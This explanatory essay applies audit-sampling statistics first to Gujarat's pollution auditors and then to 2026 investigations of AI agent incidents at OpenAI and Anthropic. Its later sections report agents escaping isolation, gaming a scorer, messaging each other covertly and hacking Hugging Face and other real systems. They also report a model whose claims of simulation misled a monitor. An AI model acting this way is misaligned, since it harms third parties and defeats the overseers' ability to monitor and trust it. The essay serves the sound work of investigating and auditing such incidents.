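Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollution and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board can strike off auditors who file false reports, but it didn't trust the reports and did little with them.

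*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the board at 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. Plants under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. Because the average fee was well below that, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

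About half of the plants, chosen at random, came under a new system. The researchers randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same place in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that their readings could be checked, but not where or when. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

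Re-measuring one reading in five is enough to catch an auditor who cheats often. A team of auditors may make 45 visits a year to 15 plants. If the team invents the results of 13 visits and the engineers repeat nine of the 45 at random, there is about a 97% chance that they repeat at least one of the invented ones. A team that invents the results of only one visit has an 80% chance of escaping, so deterring occasional cheating also depends on the threat of losing future work.

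### How often auditors reported false compliance

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced measurements at plants under the ordinary system, which allowed a direct comparison. The figures below cover all the air and water pollutants in the study:

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
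| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system thus cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The pattern of readings under the ordinary system also suggests that auditors made up figures. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. The engineers found more readings above the limit, but also more that were very low. An auditor who doesn't measure has no reason to report a very low figure, because one just under the limit is enough to show compliance.

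Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch doesn't prove that an auditor lied. An honest auditor's readings would sometimes be higher than the engineers' and sometimes lower, and over hundreds of pairs these differences should roughly cancel out.

They might not cancel out if plants cleaned up for the audit, since auditors arranged their visits in advance and the engineers didn't. Duflo and colleagues recognise this possibility. Such cleaning up can't explain most of the 29-point difference, because auditors under the new system also announced their visits and the difference there was only five points, even though a plant facing an honest auditor would have had more reason to clean up beforehand.

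The improvement also didn't depend on better auditors joining the scheme. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.41. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

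This fits the board's penalties, which gave a plant slightly over the limit little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where they polluted at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they exceeded it by less than 50%.

The evidence for lower pollution is weaker than the evidence for honest reporting. A few extremely high readings at plants under the ordinary system account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant. They argue that the high readings are genuine because those plants had a record of violations and other samples from them were also bad.

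The audits also missed plants that submitted no report, which better auditors couldn't have fixed. These made up about 30% of the plants in each year, under both systems. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others may have preferred the penalty to reporting. The final survey included plants that hadn't reported, so its estimate doesn't depend on which plants chose to report.

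### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-measurement, because every plant under the new system got all three. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, they would look for lenient ones whatever the fee. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings.

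The study gives some hints about the effects of individual parts. Pollution in the auditors' reports jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend at the start of the second year, when pay came to depend on accuracy. Under the ordinary system, auditors whose plants the engineers had recently visited also reported more accurately. But the researchers didn't randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the evidence on re-measurement tentative. Two years is also a short time, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors later.

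In a parallel experiment, the board used retired staff to increase government inspections at some plants from about two a year to four. According to preliminary results from 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds such studies, inspectors cited these plants for more violations. This shows that more visits uncover more problems, but not that the plants polluted less.

### Later reforms in India and China

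The Gujarat board adopted the experiment's main ideas. Under rules it approved in 2012 and put into effect in January 2015, it would assign auditors at random, fix their fee and have academic experts recheck their work, according to 3ie. In the experiment, however, the researchers made sure that each step happened, which the rules alone do not ensure.

India's national government adopted some of these reforms in August 2025. The Environment Audit Rules, issued by the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025), require random assignment of auditors and ban them from auditing companies they have a financial interest in. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They set up an agency to monitor auditors' performance, but their provisions on supervision don't mention random re-measurement. They also allow auditors to accept work directly from a company, without making clear how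 this fits with random assignment. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reported that experts think the scheme's integrity will depend on the auditors' independence.

Evidence from China suggests that random assignment may not secure that independence on its own. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studied private firms that the authorities assigned to run cities' air monitors. The assignments were unrelated to the cities' characteristics, as they would be in a random draw. But some cities then gave their assigned firm other contracts, and air pollution dropped around the time they signed them. The link appeared where officials were still eligible for promotion, but not where they were 58 or older.

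## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation: transcripts selected by the company

When outside researchers investigated an AI incident at OpenAI in 2026, the company chose the records they reviewed, much as polluting plants in Gujarat had chosen their own auditors. The researchers then found a way to measure how much those records left out.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack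 peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what they found and, in unusual detail, how they got their records. The most important records were transcripts, the stored logs of individual agent runs. These transcripts included each agent's inputs, outputs and actions, as well as its written reasoning about what to do next.

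### The first 285 transcripts

OpenAI chose the dates to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the researchers. These covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they concealed their actions or worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI published its own account on the same day that the researchers published theirs. The researchers had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand and did not check its claims.

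The first visit, at the end of July, was meant to be the only one. OpenAI first supplied about 80 selected transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board. The researchers asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, a copy of the whole board, which had about 1.2 million entries.

OpenAI had chosen the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internet address. This purposive selection was a sensible way to start reconstructing the attack, but it would miss any agent whose part in the attack left none of those signs. About 1,200 agents used the board, so the transcripts could cover at most a quarter of them.

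On 3 August the researchers proposed a broader set of data that would show whether they had seen everything relevant, but they were willing to go ahead without it if their report described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the data would take substantial time to assemble, and invited them back to learn more about the records they already had.

### Tracing messages to their authors

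The researchers could use the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. An agent, or a script that an agent had set up, wrote each message on the board, so a complete set of transcripts would show every message being written. The researchers could therefore draw messages at random from the board and search the transcripts for the source of each one.

On the second visit, the researchers drew 100 messages, leaving out files. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers found the author of only three. They concluded that the transcripts contained a minority of the attack activity. If the transcripts had contained half of it, a sample of 15 would include three or fewer traceable messages less than 2% of the time.

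That calculation assumes that the search finds every author present. OpenAI later searched more thoroughly and found authors for six of the 15. If half of the activity were covered, a search would find six or fewer about 30% of the time, so the corrected sample was too small to settle the matter.

OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger scale. It drew 2,000 messages, picked out about 300 that were very clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those to an author in the 285 transcripts. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Even this search missed some authors, so the true share was probably a little higher. Wijk and colleagues report the result as roughly 30%.

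The researchers' second draft was therefore based on transcripts that lacked about 70% of the attack. They had already warned in the draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI sent them its result on 12 August and invited them back to analyse a fuller set.

### What the fuller set changed

For the third visit, OpenAI searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that contained both the location of the main message board and the two letters that began agents' messages. It found 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from an unreleased research model and 122 from the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol. Combined with the earlier set, which partly overlapped with this one, the total was about 1,300.

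The new rule was much easier to assess than a search for signs of intrusion. It didn't require anyone to decide what an intrusion looks like, and a second person with access to the archive could run the same search and compare the results.

With these transcripts, the researchers could trace nearly any message to the agent that wrote it, and often to the agents that read it. This corrected at least one basic misunderstanding. They had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage of some large project, but it was the name of two agents. The second had taken over the first one's work and assigned tasks to many others. After the second visit, the researchers had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the transcripts, they could work out the order of the main projects and who had started them.

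The investigators did not have time to redo all of their earlier work. To learn whether agents understood that the attack was off limits, they had used an AI model to check between 10 and 30 of the 285 transcripts. They saw no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. Even if those transcripts were a random sample, the exception rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence if they had checked 30, or 26% if they had checked 10. Either limit would apply only to the 285 transcripts.

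The detailed evidence on motives comes from a block sample, the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An AI agent read them and classed 97 of the 100 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. It judged this to be the main motive for about 60%, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions to their exercises or other agents' transcripts. The agents that joined in that hour had just seen the board fill up with news of a successful break-in. Those that joined earlier may have had other reasons, so the percentages may not hold for all 700 agents.

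### The final test of 100 messages

The researchers repeated the completeness test on the fuller set. They drew 100 messages at random from those that agents had posted between 7 and 13 July, again leaving out files, and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the point at which each author wrote its message. It traced 93 messages to the exact action. For six more it found the author, or the author of the script that had posted the message, but not the action. It could not trace the last one. (The rows of the table in which Wijk and colleagues break down these results add up to 101, because seven messages appear in the middle group. The figures here follow their text, which has six.)

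The test answers two questions. One is whether the transcripts include the agents that wrote the messages, and one message in 100 failed on that count. The other is whether the transcripts contain the activity itself, and there seven failed. The upper limits for one and seven errors in 100 records, which accountants' tables give as 4.7% and 12.8%, show how much could be missing:

| | Missing in the sample | Best estimate of coverage | Lowest coverage compatible with the sample, at 95% confidence | Coverage according to Wijk and colleagues |
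|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents responsible for the messages | 1 of 100 | 99% | 95.3% | "well over 95%" |
| Record of the activity itself | 7 of 100 | 93% | 87.2% | "a bit over 90%" |

Both phrases fairly describe the best estimate, but neither is a safe lower limit. The sample barely supports "over 95%" on the first question, and on the second it is consistent with coverage below 90%. If exactly 10% of the activity were missing, a sample of 100 would show seven or fewer gaps about 21% of the time.

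The researchers had some other evidence for the second figure. The agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which wiped recent activity from the transcripts. Using a separate method, the researchers estimated that resets had removed 3–4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, which is consistent with the two sampled messages lost this way. Their calculation first gave 7.5%, which they considered too high, but OpenAI removed their reasons from the published version, so readers can't judge the correction. Some transcripts also break off early, and the estimate doesn't include that loss.

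The limits are also looser for messages about the attack than for the board as a whole. Fifteen messages in the second visit's sample were about Hugging Face. If the final sample contained a similar number and the AI agent found every author, the share of attack messages with a missing author could still be as high as 18%. To bring that limit below 5%, the researchers would have needed 59 attack messages with no missing authors, which would have required a total sample of about 400.

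Because the test samples messages, an agent's chance of being included depends on how many messages it posted, just as a payment's chance in monetary unit sampling depends on its size. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, or more than 50 per agent. If 100 agents that had each posted one message were missing from the transcripts, their messages would make up 0.16% of the total, and a sample of 100 messages would have about a 15% chance of including any of them. The test is therefore good evidence that no prolific agent is missing, but weak evidence about agents that posted little, which may still have read the board and acted on it.

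### Files, other channels and other dates

Agents also shared about 6,000 files on the board, split into pieces that make up 87% of its entries. The researchers decoded about 4,500 of these files but ran or inspected far fewer. Agents that shared files probably wrote messages too, so their transcripts may well be in the set, but neither test checked this.

The agents could also communicate outside the main board. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that passed through the shared software store. The researchers thought this plausible but did not examine it carefully. Some agents also exchanged files through outside services. Searches of the transcripts suggested that such channels were minor, but the transcripts came mostly from agents that had used the main board. An agent that only used other channels could be missing from both the transcripts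 and the board.

Nearly all of the records date from 7 July or later, although the period in scope began on 26 June. The researchers saw one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI wiped an earlier board, and relied on OpenAI's word that they were missing no critical steps. Agents had also used unauthorised boards in training since May and went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both fell outside the scope. OpenAI explained the scope's dates by saying that an agent first gained administrator access to the software store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Those dates are reasonable for an account of one attack, but they make the records a block, which can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's agents behaved like this in other weeks.

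OpenAI also supplied both the transcripts and the copy of the board used to check them. A complete copy of the board would have exposed the gap if OpenAI had withheld a set of transcripts, by mistake or on purpose, but the test can't detect an agent missing from both. Hugging Face's own records would provide a more independent check. It counted roughly 17,600 automated actions during the attack, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. An auditor could draw some of these at random and look for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

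### AI agents as readers

These figures describe sampling risk, or at least the completeness of the records. The researchers also had to understand the records. Many transcripts were several million tokens (words or parts of words) long. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours per transcript and 65,000 hours for all 1,300, which is nearly 40 years of full-time work.

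The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked what they could, but they mostly read passages that an agent had selected, and they acknowledge that they had to defer substantially to the agents.

The researchers caught several errors. One AI agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An agent under investigation had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI reader failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten hits, of which only three to six were genuine. An early search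 for deception missed that the agents under study had altered parts of some records.

A larger set of transcripts doesn't reduce errors like these if the same model reads all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its mistakes probably leaned towards charitable accounts and did not cancel out. It was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The researchers did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have detected it. Still, they think an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI.

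The completeness test also depended on these readers. If the AI agent fails to find an author, the records look less complete than they are, as happened with the sample of 15. A false match makes them look more complete. If two of the 99 matches in the final test were false, three authors would be missing instead of one, and the upper limit would rise from 4.7% to 7.6%.

Checking what an AI reader passed over is harder than checking what it flagged. In a hypothetical example, an AI model sorts 100,000 passages and flags 1,000 as suspicious. People can read all 1,000 and discard the false alarms. To look for missed cases, they read a random 300 of the other 99,000 and find none. That rules out a rate of missed cases above about 1%, but 1% of 99,000 is 990, so the model could still have missed nearly as many suspicious passages as it flagged.

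The researchers' timing estimates show how much the choice of test cases matters. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from places where an agent happened to look up the time. To test the method, they hid a known time and tried to predict it from the known times around it. Across about 139,000 such cases, the typical error was 12 seconds. But known times tend to cluster, so the test fell mostly on the easy stretches, and the largest error was still about nine hours. They also asked OpenAI for the correct times of ten actions that lay between known times, and their estimates were right to within a few minutes. These ten cases are in one way better evidence than the 139,000, because they include the kind of gap the method was needed for. If the ten were chosen at random, the result is still consistent with up to 26% of such estimates being badly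 wrong.

### Objections to the terms

Critics objected more to OpenAI's control over the inquiry than to the researchers' methods. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible (Fortune, 2026). He compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage, with only days to read the documents. Two other experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony, according to Common Dreams.

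In a proposal published the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR listed what outside investigators would need after a serious incident. According to The Decoder, the list included complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to run the models involved and search the training data for similar behaviour. METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months. At OpenAI, the researchers eventually got nearly complete transcripts for one week and spoke with nine members of staff. They could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers were not allowed to run that model either. The agreement also ruled out the questions about training.

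OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published version. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private draft, and OpenAI allowed 30, so they paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made changes in response. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

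Wijk and colleagues answered some of these concerns in advance. They took no payment beyond the free computing, and they stand by their conclusions. They also admit that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected some of their decisions while drafting and negotiating the text. They still call the exercise an excellent precedent, and note that OpenAI was forthcoming and shared more data when asked.

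The history of the transcripts supports both sides. OpenAI's first selection left out most of the attack, and the researchers would have published on that basis if OpenAI had not invited them back. But OpenAI confirmed the gap with a larger sample than theirs and then closed most of it. For the main board in that one week, the final test is good evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI picked convenient transcripts, because the researchers drew the messages themselves. It doesn't cover the excluded dates and questions. METR's dependence on access gives it a reason to be lenient even without a fee, much as the prospect of another contract did for auditors in Gujarat. Random assignment and central payment would not remove that reason as long as the company can refuse to open its records.

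Some of the activity outside the scope soon became public. In early September, Fortune reported on another message board, which OpenAI's agents had run on a German wiki. OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose it. Two days later, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI to ask how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. That is about a third as many messages as on the main board, although the two counts may cover different weeks and different agents.

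Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had restricted the researchers' access to information, and requested answers by 24 September. Another senator, Josh Hawley, opened his own investigation that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. METR's president gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September. In October METR published the results of a separate project. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehaving agents, and they found several new weaknesses.

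## Anthropic's search of its evaluation runs: rare events in a large archive

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began searching its archive of evaluation runs. It wanted to know whether Claude had also reached the internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it. OpenAI's researchers had to find the transcripts of an attack they knew had happened, whereas Anthropic didn't know whether its archive contained any such incident.

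Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day, Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had left a connection open.

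In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public Python registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last, an internal research model broke into a third company's application. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything, so waiting for complaints would not have worked.

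### Why a random sample would probably have missed them

Suppose an archive of N transcripts contains d incident runs, and an auditor draws n transcripts at random. Any one incident run stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If d is small, all of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the chance of missing every incident run that the auditor is willing to accept, and solving for n gives

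n ≈ N × (1 − β^(1/d))

With six incident runs in 141,006, an auditor would need to sample about 55,400 transcripts for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. A sample of 1,000 has a 4% chance. If that sample contained no incidents, the upper limit on the incident rate under the 3/n rule would still be 0.3%, or about 420 runs.

Finding one run is also much easier than finding all three incidents, because two of the incidents occurred in only one run each. In the table, an incident counts as found if the sample includes at least one of its runs.

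| Transcripts drawn at random | Chance of at least one incident run | Chance of finding all three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | almost 0% |
| 10,000 | 36% | 0.1% |
| 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 137,400 | almost 100% | 95% |

An auditor doesn't know d in advance and has to choose the smallest number of incident runs that the sample should detect. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors use the same formula to check stores of nuclear material, and can base d on how much material a bomb requires. Suppose a store has 1,000 containers with 1 kg of plutonium each, and the inspectors want to detect the loss of 8 kg. Someone would have to empty at least eight containers, so the inspectors need to check about 312 for a 95% chance of finding an empty one. An AI company has no such minimum, since a single run can do serious harm. With d equal to 1, the company would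 have to check 95% of the archive for the same chance of detection.

Random sampling works well when incidents are common. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A random sample of 11 of the 43 transcripts would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of the nine.

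The rate of six in 141,006 is far lower than nine in 43, but it covers an archive of many models and exercises, and in most of those runs the conditions for an incident may never have arisen. It is therefore a poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaves when those conditions do arise.

### Transcripts missing from the list

In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across a set of runs with internet access that its first review had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's machine. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, explains that the company had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for relevant material, because it wanted to disclose quickly.

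The list of 141,006 runs was an incomplete sampling frame, like the ambulance list that left out calls recorded on paper. Anthropic had reviewed the whole list, but the January incident was not on it, so a more careful review could not have found it.

The omission also led Anthropic to write, wrongly, in July that the earliest incident dated to April, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated this. April was the earliest date on the list, but an earlier incident had occurred in Anthropic's evaluations.

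An exact figure such as 141,006 counts only the runs that someone has found, though it can make a review look complete. If the list had left out, say, 5% of the relevant runs, about 7,400 transcripts would have gone unreviewed.

Anthropic discovered the gap more or less by accident. A deliberate completeness test could have started from Irregular's own list of runs or from the network logs, which Anthropic admits both companies could have reviewed more thoroughly. It could also have started from PyPI's record of removed packages, since PyPI's security systems automatically took down Claude's package.

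### Screening 481 million transcripts

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all the transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests the models for dangerous abilities, as well as many other evaluations, training environments and logs of agents that other agents had started. A random sample would have been impractical. With seven incident runs in the archive, the formula requires a sample of about 167 million transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one.

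Anthropic first scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses. This flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The first stage narrowed the archive enough to make the second stage possible. If all seven incident runs were among the flagged transcripts, they made up about one in 1.3 million of these, compared with one in 69 million in the whole archive. But a person reading the flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would still need about 900 years of full-time work.

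A two-stage screen finds an incident only if both stages catch it. If each stage catches 90% of the incidents that reach it, the screen catches 81%. The second stage can't recover incidents that the first missed, because it never receives those transcripts. The first stage could miss an incident if, for example, a model ran a script that contacted an outside machine and the transcript recorded only that the script had finished.

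The second stage must also limit false alarms. If Claude raised a false alarm on one flagged transcript in a thousand, people would have to review 9,200 false alarms to find seven real incident runs. Stricter instructions would reduce that work but probably also make Claude miss more incidents.

Anthropic's conclusion applies only to cases as severe as the four it already knew about. On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several other kinds of misconduct, which the company considers significantly less severe. For instance, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic says the cases identified so far had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic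 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

These cases don't contradict the result of the large-scale screening, but they show how much the total depends on what counts as an error. An auditor who counted every unauthorised action on a real website as an error would have reached a different total from the same transcripts.

### What finding the known incidents again proves

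The reassurance the screen provides depends on its sensitivity, the share of real incidents it catches. Anthropic's evidence is that the screen caught the four incidents the company already knew about. A screen with sensitivity s has an s^4 chance of catching all four, which is 5% when s is 0.47. With 95% confidence, we can therefore conclude only that the screen catches at least 47% of incidents.

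Counting runs instead of incidents would give seven out of seven and a lower limit of 65%. That would overstate the evidence, because four of the runs involved much the same attack on the same company, and a screen that detects one of them will probably detect the others.

Even 47% is too high, because it was calculated as if the four incidents were a random selection of all the incidents in the archive. Anthropic knew about them because earlier searches had found them, so they may be easier to find than most. They all came from exercises that Irregular had built, and the people who set up the screen could have known what to look for. If the true sensitivity were 47%, the screen would have a 53% chance of missing one more incident in the archive, and a 28% chance of missing both if there were two.

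A random check of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage did not flag would add little. Even if a sample of 3,000 contained no missed cases, there could still be about 470,000 in the archive, and people would have to check about 122 million transcripts to show that there were fewer than ten.

A random check is more useful in a small group where incidents are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the unflagged transcripts came from Irregular's exercises. If a random sample of 3,000 of them found no incidents, the group could contain at most 18 missed cases. All four known incidents came from such exercises, so it would make sense to have people or a more thorough model check the whole group.

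### Planted test cases

Testers can measure a screen's sensitivity directly by planting invented cases in the archive. They write transcripts of imaginary runs in which a model breaks into a real system, mix them unmarked into the archive, and count how many come out of the second stage. If the screen catches all of 59 planted cases, testers can be 95% confident that its sensitivity to cases of that kind is at least 95%. At the same confidence level, the lower bound is 99% if it catches all of 299, and about 92% if it misses one of 60.

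This takes far less work than checking millions of unflagged transcripts, and it tests both stages together. The conclusion is also clearer. If the sensitivity is at least 95%, any further incident of the kind tested has at most a 5% chance of being missed.

The right cases are hard to write. Testers who only copied the four known incidents would learn how well the screen finds similar ones, which Anthropic already knows something about. They would need to vary the type of attack, the model's explanation for it and the amount of evidence left in the transcript, ideally without help from whoever designed the screen. Since sensitivity may differ between types, they would also need around 59 cases of each type to set a 95% limit for its sensitivity. The test would still not cover types of incident that nobody thought of.

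Anthropic did a small test of this sort on a different system, the offline monitor that reads transcripts of its models' internal work, by feeding it the first three incidents. The monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's, so it would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning, leaving only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions. The monitor did flag the third incident, but probably only because the research model had identified and described the harm.

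The reader in the big screen did better on this point, since it found the Mythos 5 incident again. But the test shows that a model's account of its actions can mislead another model that reads it. Planted cases should therefore include runs in which the attacker gives a plausible innocent explanation. Testers could also run each case through the screen with and without the written reasoning to see which version it catches more often.

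### How a closer reading changed the explanation

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, and Anthropic thought it had attacked real systems because it believed this. By September the company had concluded that the models' behaviour was itself misaligned. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

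Anthropic showed each tool result from the Mythos 5 run to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of these results as probably coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also restarted the run many times from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. With extra signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

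Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and to recklessness in pursuing its task. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of being dishonest. The methods have weaknesses, because Anthropic relied heavily on other models to classify the answers and could not check every answer by hand. But the comparison between replays is fairly strong evidence, since the same classifier judged both groups.

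None of this changed the number of incidents. Anthropic had the right six transcripts on its list but misread what they showed, which is a non-sampling risk. Anthropic also corrected the September report a day after publishing it, changing the time the package had stayed on PyPI from about 90 minutes to less than an hour, and the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered from several to one.

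The third incident shows another limit of reading transcripts, which is that each one records only one of the many ways a run could have gone. In this run the research model, Anthropic's most recent, stopped once it recognised a real company, and in July Anthropic took some comfort from that. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in just 5.5% of replays. It might still have stopped later. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would need about 120 actions to reach an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued much longer.

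Anthropic had also tentatively suggested that newer models might respond better to signs that a target is real. The fourth incident complicates this, because the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon the exercise after losing its target, and failed only because the command didn't work. However, it was trying to quit an impossible task and hadn't recognised that its later targets were unrelated, so it isn't an example of good behaviour either.

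Simulated exercises provide a better comparison of the models than four incidents do. In 150 runs of a task that a model could solve only by going out of scope, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in 21% and 22%. The newest models are clearly better than Mythos 5 on this test, but models have not improved steadily from one release to the next. The rates may be too high because the software running the exercise was set up to provoke such actions.

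### METR's review

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both agree. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those OpenAI gave the researchers who investigated its incident.

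Anthropic widened METR's access further in October. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish assessments of incidents without Anthropic's approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data.

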